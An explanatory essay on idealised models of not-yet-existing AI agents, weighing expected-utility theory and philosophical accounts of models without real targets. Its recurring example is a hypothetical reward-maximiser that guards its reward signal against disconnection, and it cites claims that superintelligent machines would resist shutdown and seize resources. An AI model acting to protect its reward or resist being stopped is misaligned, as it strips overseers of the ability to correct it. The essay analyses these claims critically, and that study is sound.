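# Idealised models of AI agents that do not yet exist: what they can explain and how to judge them

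## Why theorists model AI agents that do not yet exist

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are and how they reason. AI safety researchers do most of it, mainly using mathematics and philosophy. In this field, an agent is roughly a system that pursues goals. It has some picture of the world and picks actions that lead to outcomes it ranks highly. People are agents, and perhaps some computer programs are too. Researchers in the field care most about agents that would be far more capable than people, and nobody has built one.

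A theorist who wants to know how very capable machines will behave, for instance whether they would let their operators switch them off, has no such machine to watch. So she invents one on paper, usually a perfect reasoner with a precisely stated goal and as much computing power as it needs, and works out what it would do. For example, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. They conclude that a superintelligent machine would by default have an incentive to acquire resources that people are using, and to resist anyone who tried to stop or alter it. Their argument doesn't rest on measurements of any machine, so readers have to decide how much a conclusion about an invented agent tells them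 about a real one.

The usual reason for modelling AI agents before they exist is that people may get only one chance to build them safely. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, thinks this makes theory unusually important, though researchers dispute how much experiments on existing AI systems could add. He hopes for a mathematical account of agents that would do for them what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies, or what the Church–Turing thesis did for computing by tying the informal idea of a step-by-step procedure to an exact definition. He says the field does not yet have one.

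### Models and their targets

A model is something people study in place of its target, the thing they want to draw conclusions about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, whose target is the full-size car. In agent foundations, the model is usually mathematical. Soares and Fallenstein describe the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the pressing. Here the model is an agent with those preferences, and the target is some future machine with an off switch.

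The car designer can compare her model with the real car, but a theorist modelling AI agents that do not yet exist has no real agent to compare with the model. The designer can therefore see that her model is faithful in shape but not in material. Even then, inferring from the model to the real thing can go wrong. An engineer who measures the water resistance on a 1:100 model of a ship cannot multiply by a hundred to get the resistance on the ship, because the relation is nonlinear and finding it takes a thorough study of the case.

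Models depart from their targets in two ways. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood, such as treating the ice on a rink as frictionless or giving an agent unlimited memory. An abstraction leaves out a feature without misrepresenting it. A street map that omits the height of the buildings is an abstraction, and so is a description of an agent's choices that omits the hardware it runs on. Many models contain both. A standard model of the solar system abstracts by including little about the planets except their positions over time, and it idealises by treating them as perfect spheres.

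The line between the two is less clear in other cases. Suppose a theorist leaves out how long an agent takes to decide. If her conclusion holds only for an agent that decides instantly, she has in effect assumed something false. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Some reserve "abstraction" for descriptions that stay true, while others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records, allow an abstraction to be false when it neglects a factor that makes a causal difference. For someone judging a model, the label matters less than whether including the missing feature would have changed the result.

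### The expected-utility maximiser

Hallgren (2026) writes in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that when AI safety researchers talk about agent foundations, they typically picture agents that maximise utility and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. For each action, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

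Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* has a convenient example. A commuter can take the bus or walk, and thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely.

| Action | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 | (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 | (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −1) = −1 |

The bus is the better choice, since −0.5 is more than −1. It remains so as long as the probability of light traffic is above one third, and below that the commuter should walk. The theory gives a definite prediction once the theorist has filled in the table, which is a large part of its appeal.

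The utilities come from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method assigns Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. It then asks the traveller to compare a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the traveller finds the two equally attractive when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4. A utility function of this kind summarises how an agent ranks options and gambles. It need not be a quantity stored anywhere inside the agent, even when someone says that a machine "has" one.

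The method works only if the traveller always has an answer. Decision theorists call this condition completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. Completeness is plausible when the options are two investment portfolios, but much less so when they are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a verdict in such cases, and ask only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself.

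Some economists avoid the difficulty by defining preference as whatever an agent chooses. Completeness then holds automatically, because the agent has to do something, but we learn little about the agent by assuming it. If preferences do have gaps, theorists can represent the agent with a set of utility functions instead of one. Under one common rule, the agent then rejects an option only if another option is at least as good on every function in the set and better on at least one. Several options may remain, so theorists can no longer make the sharp prediction from the bus example.

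The table also lists every action and every relevant state of the world. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, notes that normative models, which set out how an agent ought to choose, usually place the decision-maker inside a complete and correctly specified model of the decision. He studies decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in advance. Real search processes sometimes find options that nobody listed. Soares and Fallenstein describe engineers who set a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A theorist listing the algorithm's options beforehand would almost certainly have left that one out. This is a problem for the expected-utility picture, because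 the ability to find options that people miss is much of what makes a very capable machine worrying.

Finally, the model assumes that calculation takes no time or computing power. This is a fair simplification for two actions and two states. But a machine that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than three thousand years. Theorists in agent foundations assume a perfect reasoner that has the answer without doing this search.

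None of these assumptions is new. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* attributed similar versions of all three to the "economic man" of traditional economics: ample knowledge of his surroundings, a stable system of preferences, and the skill to calculate which course of action serves them best. The paper, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, called for an account of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually possess. Simon could point to real business firms to show where the model of economic man was wrong, but neither critics nor defenders of the ideal AI agent have a comparable population of superintelligent machines to use as evidence.

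### The problem of epistemic access

Science and engineering are dependable largely because people can try something and look at the result, as when a grower plants a field to test a new crop. Such testing helps less in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because its researchers want to know about systems that do not exist yet. Nora Ammann, an alignment researcher, calls this the problem of epistemic access. According to the post *the space of systems and the space of maps*, people also lack direct access, in a weaker sense, to systems they can already interact with. For example, an engineer can run a large neural network without knowing why it behaves as it does.

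Ammann imagines a space of all possible forms of intelligent behaviour and sorts research by how it explores that space. In one strategy, tinkering, researchers use trial and error to learn how current machine-learning systems fail and what makes them safer. They hope that some of the lessons will carry over to more advanced systems. Most AI safety research takes this approach. It produces real evidence, but the evidence comes from systems at the edge of what people already know how to build, and more advanced systems may be very different.

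Another strategy is to study intelligence that already exists in nature and society. The favourite example is evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced humans, who pursue many other things. This gives alignment researchers a real case of a search process with one objective producing a creature with different ones. The strategy assumes that intelligence is a real phenomenon with features that natural and artificial systems share, which people can doubt. Hallgren describes a slime mould, a brainless, single-celled organism that finds the shortest route to food through a maze. A control theorist models it as a set of feedback loops, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist may deny that it is an agent at all. They are all looking at the same organism, so observation alone has not settled what to count as an agent.

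Ammann describes idealisation as a research strategy that starts from theories of good reasoning, such as decision theory. Researchers extrapolate from these theories to agents that reason perfectly, and ask how those agents would behave and what would make them safe. She credits this approach with theoretical clarity. It also frees researchers from assuming that advanced AI will be an extension of today's machine learning. But it loses empirical grounding, because results about perfect reasoners are hard to check against anything. Ammann leaves open whether the different assumptions make the results more or less relevant to future machines. That seems right, because the answer depends on what those machines turn out to be like. The three strategies overlap in practice, and some research programmes mix tinkering with idealisation.

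Soares and Fallenstein use chess to show why an idealised theory can be useful. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the final positions. No machine can build the full tree, but Shannon's description made clear what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for general intelligence.

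Shannon's chess example is a good one, but it makes the strategy look better than it is for general agents. The rules of chess list every legal move and define checkmate exactly, so the assumption of known options is true for chess, and Shannon had to idealise only the computing power. A theorist of general agents must also idealise the list of options and the preferences.

### Reference, explanation and guidance

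Arguments about ideal agents often make no progress because people confuse three questions about a model: whether it refers to anything, whether it explains anything, and whether it should guide anyone. Philosophers of science already separate the first two. They treat how models represent as a question of semantics, and how people learn and explain with them as a question of epistemology.

The answers can differ for the same model. The 1:100 ship refers to a real ship, but an engineer who scales up its resistance in the obvious way will still get the wrong answer. The bus calculation may be sound advice for a commuter who has never multiplied a probability by a utility, so it can guide him without explaining how he travels to work. Shannon's player searches the whole tree, which no real machine will ever do, but programmers still used it as a guide. Conversely, an explanation of how people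 gamble away their savings can be accurate without giving anyone a reason to copy them.

The objection that no such agent exists is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only whether the model describes something real. Soares and Fallenstein claim that a theory of reliable decision-making supplies the concepts for designing and judging practical methods, even if the theory is too idealised to implement. The objection does not refute that claim, which is about guidance and needs its own evidence. But their defence does not help someone who uses the same theory to predict what a particular machine will do. Some of the confusion arises because "agent foundations" covers several kinds of work. Altair notes that some researchers in the field ask what an ideal agent should do, others ask which systems count as agents, and others ask how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.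 A perfect reasoner could be the right model for the first group and a poor one for the second.

### How far the agents are still imaginary

When Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014, an AI system that could take a goal in ordinary language and work towards it over many steps was hypothetical. In 2026 companies sell such systems and call them agents, though people dispute whether the word fits. Hallgren complains that people apply it to language models without clear foundations, while the same systems are used for tasks as serious as financial trading and medical diagnosis. Altair (2025) maintained in *Agent foundations* that powerful agents did not exist and that existing models did not display the phenomenon he wanted to understand. A reader replied that the models were already somewhat agentic and somewhat intelligent, and asked whether the theory really offered no insight into them.

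Splitting agency into parts makes the reader's "somewhat" easier to handle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and treats an agent as dangerous only when it has all three. The agents of 2026 have wide affordances, since their users let them run programs and send messages, and they keep to a task for a while. It is much less clear that they have stable goals of their own beyond the task. So "does not yet exist" has become a matter of degree, and the degree varies by property.

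Real systems will never have some of the ideal agent's properties. AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect reward-maximising agent, needs more computation than any computer could ever perform. A theorist who draws a conclusion from an ideal agent therefore needs to know which of the agent's properties the conclusion depends on. If it depends on persistence in pursuing a goal, she can begin to look for that in existing systems, but if it depends on unlimited computation, which no machine will have, she needs some other reason to think the conclusion applies to real systems.

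## Saying what the model is about when nothing real matches it

Claims about ideal agents, such as "An ideal reward-maximiser would protect its reward signal", often sound like ordinary claims of fact. A reward signal is the stream of scores a system receives for what it does, and an ideal reward-maximiser is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is its total score. Nobody has built such an agent, so it is not obvious what the claim is about or what would make it true.

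A small model shows why an agent might guard its reward signal. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of reward a day for a hundred days, but there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will disconnect the signal after the first day, ending its rewards. The agent can prevent this by spending the first day guarding the signal and giving up that day's reward. If it guards, it earns 99. If it doesn't, it can expect 1 + (0.95 × 99) = 95.05, so it guards. With only ten days to run, it would earn 9 by guarding and could expect 1 + (0.95 × 9) = 9.55 by not guarding, so it would take the risk. With N days to run and a probability p of disconnection, the agent guards when p × (N − 1) is greater than 1.

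Nobody will dispute the model's arithmetic, but it describes an invented agent. The result matters because people want to use it to draw conclusions about machines, and philosophers of science disagree about how that is possible when the machine does not exist.

### The denotation puzzle

A model denotes its target when it stands for it, as the name "Canada" stands for Canada. Some philosophers hold that people can use a model to draw conclusions about a target only if the model denotes it. Verreault-Julien (2022), in *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, explains that this is a problem for models of things that don't exist, because denotation is a relation between two things and can't hold if one of them is missing. A model of a non-existent machine would then stand for nothing, and nobody could learn about the machine from it. Yet scientists regularly reason with such models. Biologists model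 populations with many sexes, economists model economies in perfect equilibrium, and both groups seem to learn from these models.

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen have an elaborate account of representation that relies on denotation. They call it DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. *Imagination extended and embedded* (Knuuttila 2017) explains how the parts fit together. Take the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a hydraulic model of an economy in which water runs through tubes and collects in tanks. An economist uses the machine to stand for some country's economy, which is denotation. The machine exemplifies certain properties, which means that it both has them and serves as a sample of them, as a tailor's swatch does with its colour. A key translates these properties into ones an economy could have, turning litres of water into sums of money much as the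 key of a map turns centimetres into kilometres. The economist then imputes the translated properties to the economy, and she may be right or wrong.

Frigg and Nguyen discuss models without a real target, such as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, a medium that turned out not to exist. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, they call the model an ether-representation, but not a representation of ether. In the same sense, a picture can be a unicorn-picture, and we can recognise it as one even though unicorns don't exist.

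The hundred-day agent is likewise an ideal-agent-representation. It exemplifies guarding, but no ideal agent exists to which anyone could impute that property. On this account, the sentence about the reward signal is true or false of the world only after the theorist has picked a target that exists, such as the programs that some company trains with rewards, and supplied a key. The hard part is supplying the key, which has to turn "guards when p × (N − 1) is greater than 1" into something a real program could do, perhaps "tends to resist losing its score when it has a long time to run". The sentence is then true if those programs have that tendency.

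Philosophers disagree about whether DEKI requires a model's target to be actual. Verreault-Julien groups it with accounts on which a model of a non-actual target fails to represent, and he counts this against DEKI because scientists use such models successfully. Knuuttila and Koskinen (2020), in *Synthetic fictions*, describe it as a general account whose targets can be actual or fictional. If they are right, Frigg and Nguyen avoid the conflict with scientific practice, but someone must then explain how a model can denote something that does not exist.

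A theorist's model of an advanced future machine might be like a name that a couple chooses before conceiving a child. The name may or may not come to belong to somebody. If an engineer builds the machine in twenty years, we could say that the model represented it all along, though the theorist cannot know this when she writes. This account does not help with a reward-maximiser that needs unlimited computing power, because nobody could build one.

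### Models as make-believe

Many philosophers have turned to Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which people play games of make-believe with props. Children in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears. A stump behind a bush is then a bear in the game, even if no child has noticed it. Walton calls the rules that connect props with what the players are to imagine "principles of generation". In Frigg's version for science, the written description of a model is the prop, and the rules include mathematics and background theory. A claim is true in the model if the description and the rules together require people to imagine it.

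This view accounts well for how theorists work with models. "The agent protects its reward signal" is true in the game with a hundred days and false in the game with ten. A theorist can be wrong about her own model if she makes an arithmetic mistake, just as a child can miss a stump. The view also doesn't require anyone to believe that ideal agents exist.

The difficulty comes when she compares the imaginary agent with a real machine. Frigg suggests that she compares properties, since the model brings certain properties to mind and a real system may have similar ones. Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, recalls his own objection that properties nothing has are not much easier to accept than objects that don't exist. Amie Thomasson answers that there are undemanding ways of accepting such properties. She also proposes that a model system is an abstract artefact,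 something people create through their activities, like a law or a symphony. Godfrey-Smith is willing to grant this but doubts that it helps. A physical object limits what people can correctly say about it in ways they did not decide on, whereas Hamlet adds no limits beyond those in the play and in how people talk about it. Accepting Hamlet as an abstract object is useful for literary history but does little for someone who wants to know whether a real machine resembles the agent in the model.

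Knuuttila adds that scientists can access one another's imaginings only through equations, diagrams and programs, and the choice among these matters. The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey originally described whole populations with differential equations. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman rebuilt it as a model of individual animals, which let researchers study local encounters that the equations leave out. If both versions describe the same imagined ecosystem, and that ecosystem is what represents the real one, it is hard to explain why the change made such a difference. A similar question arises for agents, because a table of utilities and a computer program may seem to describe the same ideal agent even though only the program has a running time.

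Adam Toon and Arnon Levy keep the make-believe but drop the imaginary system. In their view, a modeller describes a real thing as simpler than it is. When Vito Volterra modelled fish in the Mediterranean, he was describing those fish. Levy says that such a description can be partly true. Statements about an ideal gas contain some truths about real gases, which remain when we set the simplifications aside. Our sentence would then be about existing programs trained with rewards, which we imagine as perfect maximisers. It would be partly true if some of what it says held of those programs without the assumption that they maximise perfectly.

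Toon and Levy's approach needs no odd objects, but it does need a real target from the start. On this approach, a theorist who insists that she is not talking about today's programs has nothing to describe. Knuuttila also objects that the approach removes the distance between model and target, which scientists need in order to ask how well the model fits the target.

### Possible agents and fictional agents

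Another answer is that the model is about a possibility. Verreault-Julien quotes Weisberg as saying that the targets of hypothetical models are "nothing at all" or, with more nuance, possibilities. Weisberg sets aside the metaphysics of possibilities. On his view, the sentence is true if ideal reward-maximisers protect their signals in the possible situations it is about. Its scope therefore has to be stated. The hundred-day and ten-day cases are both possible, but the agent protects its signal in only one, so the sentence is false if it is about every possible ideal reward-maximiser.

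If the model is about possibilities, someone has to explain what possibilities are and how people find out about them. This is the problem of epistemic access again, and it is worse for agents with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, because the laws of physics rule them out. A theorist modelling such an agent would be describing situations with different physics and would need a reason to think that machines in this world would behave similarly.

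Mauricio Suárez treats the targets of such models as fictional or imaginary and holds that it makes no difference whether they exist, as long as modellers follow the norms for legitimate inference from a model to its target. The sentence about the reward signal is then correct if those norms permit someone to infer it from the model. Verreault-Julien objects that this still appears to commit us to fictional objects, whose properties nobody can check. One can reply with a thin theory of truth, on which a statement needs nothing in the world to make it true, but he points out that such theories are also contentious.

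*Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* (Knuuttila, 2021) observes that accounts like Suárez's deliberately do not explain why a model gives anyone knowledge. This may be harmless in a mature science, where researchers have corrected their norms of inference many times after failed predictions. Researchers who reason from ideal agents to advanced machines have had few such corrections, so they could all agree on an unreliable pattern of inference.

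### Models as artefacts

Knuuttila starts with the question a model was built to answer. She treats the model as an artefact, an artificial system of dependencies. On her account, what we can learn from it depends on how it was built and on the tools used to build it, such as equations, software or living cells.

She separates two things that people call representation. To a driver who knows the system of traffic signs, a dangerous-bend sign means the same in a warehouse as it does by a road. This is internal representation. The sign also represents a particular bend outside that system only when workers put it up before one, and they can put it in the wrong place. Similarly, the hundred-day agent internally represents guarding a signal. The claim that it also represents any machine needs separate support from experiments, other models and background theory.

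Knuuttila's economic example shows that a model can be useful without a real target. Milton Friedman argued that changes in the money supply cause changes in income, citing evidence that turning points in money came before turning points in income. In 1970 James Tobin built a model economy that produced the same timing even though money only responded to income and had no causal role. Tobin said he did not believe that any real economy worked this way. He used the model only to show that Friedman's evidence on timing did not establish what caused what.

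A model of an ideal agent can be useful in the same way. The hundred-day agent guards its reward signal, but it has no instincts and only maximises a sum. Guarding a reward signal therefore does not prove that a machine has an instinct for self-preservation, and this holds whether or not anyone ever builds such an agent.

On the artefact account, the sentence is true of the model because of how guarding depends on p and N in its construction. That is easy to check, but the account gives us no way to infer anything about a machine from it. Tobin never said whether an economy even roughly like his could exist, and it is just as open whether a machine even roughly like the hundred-day agent could.

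### Conditionals and approximation

Godfrey-Smith offers a way of getting from the model to the world. He accepts that scientists talk as if they were studying imaginary systems, but he thinks an observer can explain their success without such systems. What comes out of a piece of modelling is usually a conditional of the form "if A, then C". A is the whole set-up of the model, with all its simplifications, and nothing in the actual world satisfies it exactly. The conditional can still be useful because real things may come close to A. He sets out a typical chain of reasoning in five steps, which the reward-maximiser fits well:

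1. If something were an ideal reward-maximiser in the situation described, it would protect its reward signal.
2. If something were approximately an ideal reward-maximiser in approximately that situation, it would approximately protect its reward signal.
3. So either this machine and its situation are not approximately like that, or it will approximately protect its signal.
4. They are approximately like that.
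5. So the machine will approximately protect its reward signal.

The modelling supplies only step 1. Step 2 may be reasonable, but it does not follow logically from step 1. If an object is nearly an ideal pendulum and swings through a small angle, its frequency is nearly constant. But a credit card number with one wrong digit does not produce a nearly correct payment. Modellers have to know which kind of case they have, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this takes skill and knowledge of the particular case more than general rules. It helps if several models with different simplifications give the same result.

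The hundred-day agent can be either kind of case. Suppose it departs from the ideal by misjudging the chance of disconnection, which is really 5 per cent. It will still guard unless its estimate is below about 1 per cent, so it behaves like the pendulum. Now suppose instead that it does its daily work perfectly but has no idea that anyone could disconnect the signal. It earns as much reward on an ordinary day as the ideal agent, but it will never guard anything. "Approximately an ideal reward-maximiser" can therefore mean that a machine scores nearly as well or that it reasons in nearly the same way, and the inference requires the second. Step 4 has the same ambiguity, and it is also the step that needs evidence about an actual machine. Godfrey-Smith leaves open what it takes to satisfy a condition approximately, so a theorist who follows him must settle that for her own case.

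The mathematics alone does not make the conditional in step 1 true. Seven plus five is twelve, but whether you will have twelve marbles after putting seven on a table and adding five depends on the marbles and the table. Similarly, a claim about what an agent would do depends on the physical thing that does the choosing. Because that thing might break down on its way to the signal, "would" is strictly too strong. Alan Hájek argues on such grounds that most everyday claims about what would have happened are false. Godfrey-Smith has some sympathy with the view that such claims can be better or worse without being true or false, though his account of modelling does not depend on it.

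Of the accounts discussed so far, this one seems the most useful for agent theory. It lets a theorist build a model without having a real target or assuming a realm of possible or fictional agents. It also shows which steps still need evidence, though it does not make those steps easier.

### The reply that the targets are real after all

Verreault-Julien thinks much of the puzzle rests on a mistake about what the models are for. He sets two conditions for an account of these models. It should agree with practice, making sense of the fact that scientists successfully reason with them. It should also be parsimonious, and not bring in objects whose existence is doubtful or about which nobody could know anything. On his reading, DEKI is parsimonious but conflicts with practice, while Weisberg's and Suárez's accounts agree with practice but bring in such objects. He tries to meet both conditions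 by proposing that most of these models have actual targets.

His best case is the ratchet and pawl, which Richard Feynman discussed in his physics lectures. Gas molecules knock a small paddle wheel about at random, and a ratchet lets its axle turn in only one direction. The machine seems able to do work for ever without fuel, but it can't, because when everything is at the same temperature the pawl jiggles too, and the wheel slips back as often as it goes forward. Weisberg takes the target to be a machine that the laws of nature make impossible, but he also says that we learn from the model why our world cannot contain such a machine. Verreault-Julien replies that our world is actual. Feynman used the machine to explain a limit on the work that people can get from heat engines, and British patent examiners use the same physics to reject real designs for perpetual motion machines.

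He treats two other famous models in the same way. John Maynard Smith and George Price used the Hawk–Dove model, which contains imaginary animals with simple fighting strategies, to show how natural selection on individuals could explain why real animals hold back in fights. Nobody thinks actual markets satisfy the assumptions of general equilibrium theory, but economists compare real markets with it to find where they are inefficient. In each case, what the model depicts (its content) differs from what people use it to reason about (its target). George Orwell's *Animal Farm* likewise depicts talking pigs, but its target is Soviet communism.

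We can read the sentence about reward signals this way too. Programs trained with rewards exist, as do the methods for training them. An engineer might use the hundred-day agent as the patent examiner uses thermodynamics, to object that a proposed design gives a program a reason to interfere with its operators. A fact about an actual design would then make her conclusion true. This is a sensible reading of a good deal of agent foundations. But the engineer is in a much weaker position than the examiner, because his law has been tested on countless real engines, while her theory of choice has not been confirmed for advanced machines and people themselves do not reliably follow it.

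Verreault-Julien considers the objection that many models represent possible states of a system, such as a coffee mug that is broken in the model and whole in reality. He answers that the target is still the actual mug, which is breakable. By the same reasoning, a model of what an existing program would do with more memory is about that program. But although a broken mug is still the same mug, a program that engineers have retrained with a thousand times the computing power may share little with the old one except its name. At some point the theorist is describing a different system rather than what the actual one could do.

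He does not claim that all models have actual targets. He concedes that Maxwell's model has none if physicists take the ether itself as its target, though it has one if they use it to reason about electromagnetism. The same model may give wrong answers about the ether and right ones about electromagnetism. A theorist who says that her model is about a superintelligent machine, and not about any present program or design, is in the same position as the physicist who takes the ether as his target, except that her machine may one day exist.

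### Models without targets, and targets that change

A model with a non-actual target differs from a targetless model, though philosophers sometimes use "targetless" for both. Mathematicians study some cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, because they find them interesting. These models are targetless if nobody uses them to reason about anything else. The hundred-day agent is targetless if a theorist only wants to know when it guards, in which case the condition p × (N − 1) > 1 is the whole result. Once she says that a company should worry about it, the model has a target, whether or not the machine she has in mind exists. Verreault-Julien is tempted to call the ether model targetless too, because nothing real matches it. It is better to keep the word for models that nobody uses to reason about anything else, because a model with a non-actual target, unlike a targetless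 one, can mislead people about the world.

A model's target can also change while people are working on the model. In *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, Stuart and Kozlov distinguish ordinary abstraction, which leaves out details of a fixed target, from what they call generative abstraction, which creates a new target and leaves the old one behind. They compare generative abstraction to abstract painting, where a painter may begin with a tree and remove details until the picture is no longer of a tree and may express something else.

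Their main scientific case comes from Nancy Nersessian's study of a neuroengineering laboratory. The researchers wanted to know how brains learn. They took neurons from mouse embryos, separated them, and let them grow new connections on an 8-by-8 grid with 60 electrodes. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish, which the researchers regarded as noise. One of them built a computer model of the dish, using what was known about it and figures from the neuroscience literature. In the model he could follow individual neurons, and he found that the bursts fell into about ten types. The researchers then began to study the bursts, and later used what they had learned to train dishes connected to robots. When the scientists had to say what the computer model was a model of, some said learning, some said cortical neurons, and some said it was a model of itself.

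If abstraction only leaves details out, a scientist can in principle put them back and get a more accurate model. That does not work when the model's target has changed. Adding details of a human liver cell to a model of the simplest possible cell makes the model worse, because the cell it describes is less simple. Stuart and Kozlov think such cases are a problem for Toon and Levy's view that a model is always about some real thing. On that view, a model whose target has changed would count as a bad description of its old target, even where the change was an improvement. They advise scientists to keep track of their targets, since evidence that supported a model of the old target does not automatically support a model of the new one.

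A typical ideal agent may begin as a model of people who make choices. The theorist removes their forgetfulness and fatigue and adds unlimited memory and computing power. The resulting agent has a theory of its own, and putting the fatigue back would tell her about people, not about ideal agents. Because she still calls it an "agent", it is easy to miss the change and cite evidence about human choices to support a claim about machines.

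### Models of things people mean to build

Some models have non-existent targets that engineers want to make. Synthetic biologists, for example, design living systems that are not found in nature and then try to produce them. Philosophers often treat a model of how something could work as a temporary aid, which scientists drop once they know how it does work. Koskinen (2017), in *Synthetic biology and the search for alternative genetic systems*, argues that models in synthetic biology have a different standing. Biologists already know that natural genes are made of DNA (in some viruses, RNA), but they can still ask whether another molecule could do the same job. A model of such a molecule is a design hypothesis that they can test by trying to make the molecule. Koskinen adds that failed attempts are also informative, because they narrow the range of designs that might work.

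Knuuttila and Koskinen examine two such projects. One aims at a minimal cell, which has only what it needs to be alive. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made JCVI-syn1.0, a bacterium with a synthetic genome. They redesigned the already very small genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides* on a computer, ordered it as 1,100 pieces of DNA, joined the pieces in yeast and transplanted the result into a related species. They then disabled genes to see which ones the cell could do without, and arrived at JCVI-syn3.0 in 2016. It had 473 genes, and the researchers did not know what 149 of them did.

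They called it "a working approximation to a minimal cell". The modest wording was appropriate. The cell lives in a laboratory medium that supplies all its nutrients, and it would need other genes in other conditions. There is also no single minimal genome, because a comparison of a thousand genomes revealed essentially no gene shared by all organisms without a cell nucleus. Attempts to assemble a living cell from non-living parts had got less far. When Knuuttila and Koskinen wrote in 2020, researchers had copied RNA inside a fatty bubble, but nobody had made a complete cell from such parts.

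The other project looks for alternatives to DNA. Chemists have replaced the sugar in its backbone with other molecules and added new letters to its four-letter alphabet. One system from 2019 has eight letters. In 2017 researchers reported *E. coli* bacteria that could store and read out information in an extra, unnatural pair of letters. These are real molecules that do part of what a genetic system does. As of 2020, however, no self-sustaining organism ran entirely on an alternative system, and it was uncertain whether one could.

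A third case, from Knuuttila's 2021 paper, is closer to agent theory because it began with a mathematical model. The repressilator is a loop of three genes, each of which suppresses the next. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler wrote equations for the amounts of protein and messenger RNA, ran simulations to find conditions in which the amounts would rise and fall regularly, and then put the circuit into *E. coli*. The circuit oscillated, which somewhat surprised Elowitz, but the rhythm was noisy and differed from cell to cell. Other researchers built an electronic version and synchronised a population of the circuits, but they could not explain why the bacteria did not synchronise.

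Verreault-Julien would say that even models of alternative genetic systems have actual targets. Knuuttila and Koskinen think these models mainly serve to explore what does not yet exist, which seems closer to what the biologists were doing. They also observe that neither the minimal cell nor the alternative genetic system was well defined before people began to build it. The biologists started with a rough idea and made it more specific as they worked. Being able to imagine a system was poor evidence that it was possible.

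Suppose the sentence about the reward signal is a design hypothesis. It would be true if a machine built to that design protected its signal, and testing it would mean building one. But this case differs from the one in synthetic biology. The biologists held a known function fixed, such as carrying genetic information, and DNA showed that at least one molecule could perform it. No superintelligent machine exists to provide similar evidence. At most, an engineer could build an approximation to the ideal agent, as JCVI-syn3.0 approximates a minimal cell. Also, most people who say that an ideal reward-maximiser would protect its signal mean it as a warning. A biologist can change a cell that doesn't match its blueprint, but if a machine doesn't match the warning, the warning was wrong about that machine. If the machine does match, finding out may be dangerous.

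### What to write down

A modeller can start without deciding which philosopher is right, but she should state her target, because the accounts disagree most where the target is vague. Maxwell set a good example in his work on lines of force. He said plainly that the imaginary fluid he used was "merely a collection of imaginary properties", not even a hypothetical fluid.

She should also state the claim's scope (the agents and situations it covers) and the exact conditional she is claiming. The table does this for three claims that the same sentence about reward signals could express.

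| | The model itself | Present programs | A future machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | None; the claim is about the hundred-day agent and its variants | Programs that a company now trains with rewards | A program, not yet built, that plans better than people do |
| Scope | N days to run, a probability p of disconnection after the first day, and a guard that costs one day's reward and always works | Programs that can affect the source of their reward and have many steps left to run | Programs that can do this and whose training has given them the goal of getting reward |
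| Conditional | If p × (N − 1) is greater than 1, the agent guards its signal | If such a program chooses roughly by expected total reward, it will usually give up a little reward to keep the signal | If someone built such a program and it chose roughly by expected total reward, it would usually do the same |

The arithmetic proves only the conditional about the model itself. An engineer could test the conditional about present programs by giving some of them the chance to guard their reward. Nobody can yet directly test the conditional about a future machine, and its scope includes an assumption missing from the model, that training with rewards produces a program that wants reward. A critic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that assumption, so repeating the arithmetic does not answer her. If the theorist later changes the target, she should fill in a new column and ask again what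 supports the conditional.

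## Choosing what the model is meant to explain

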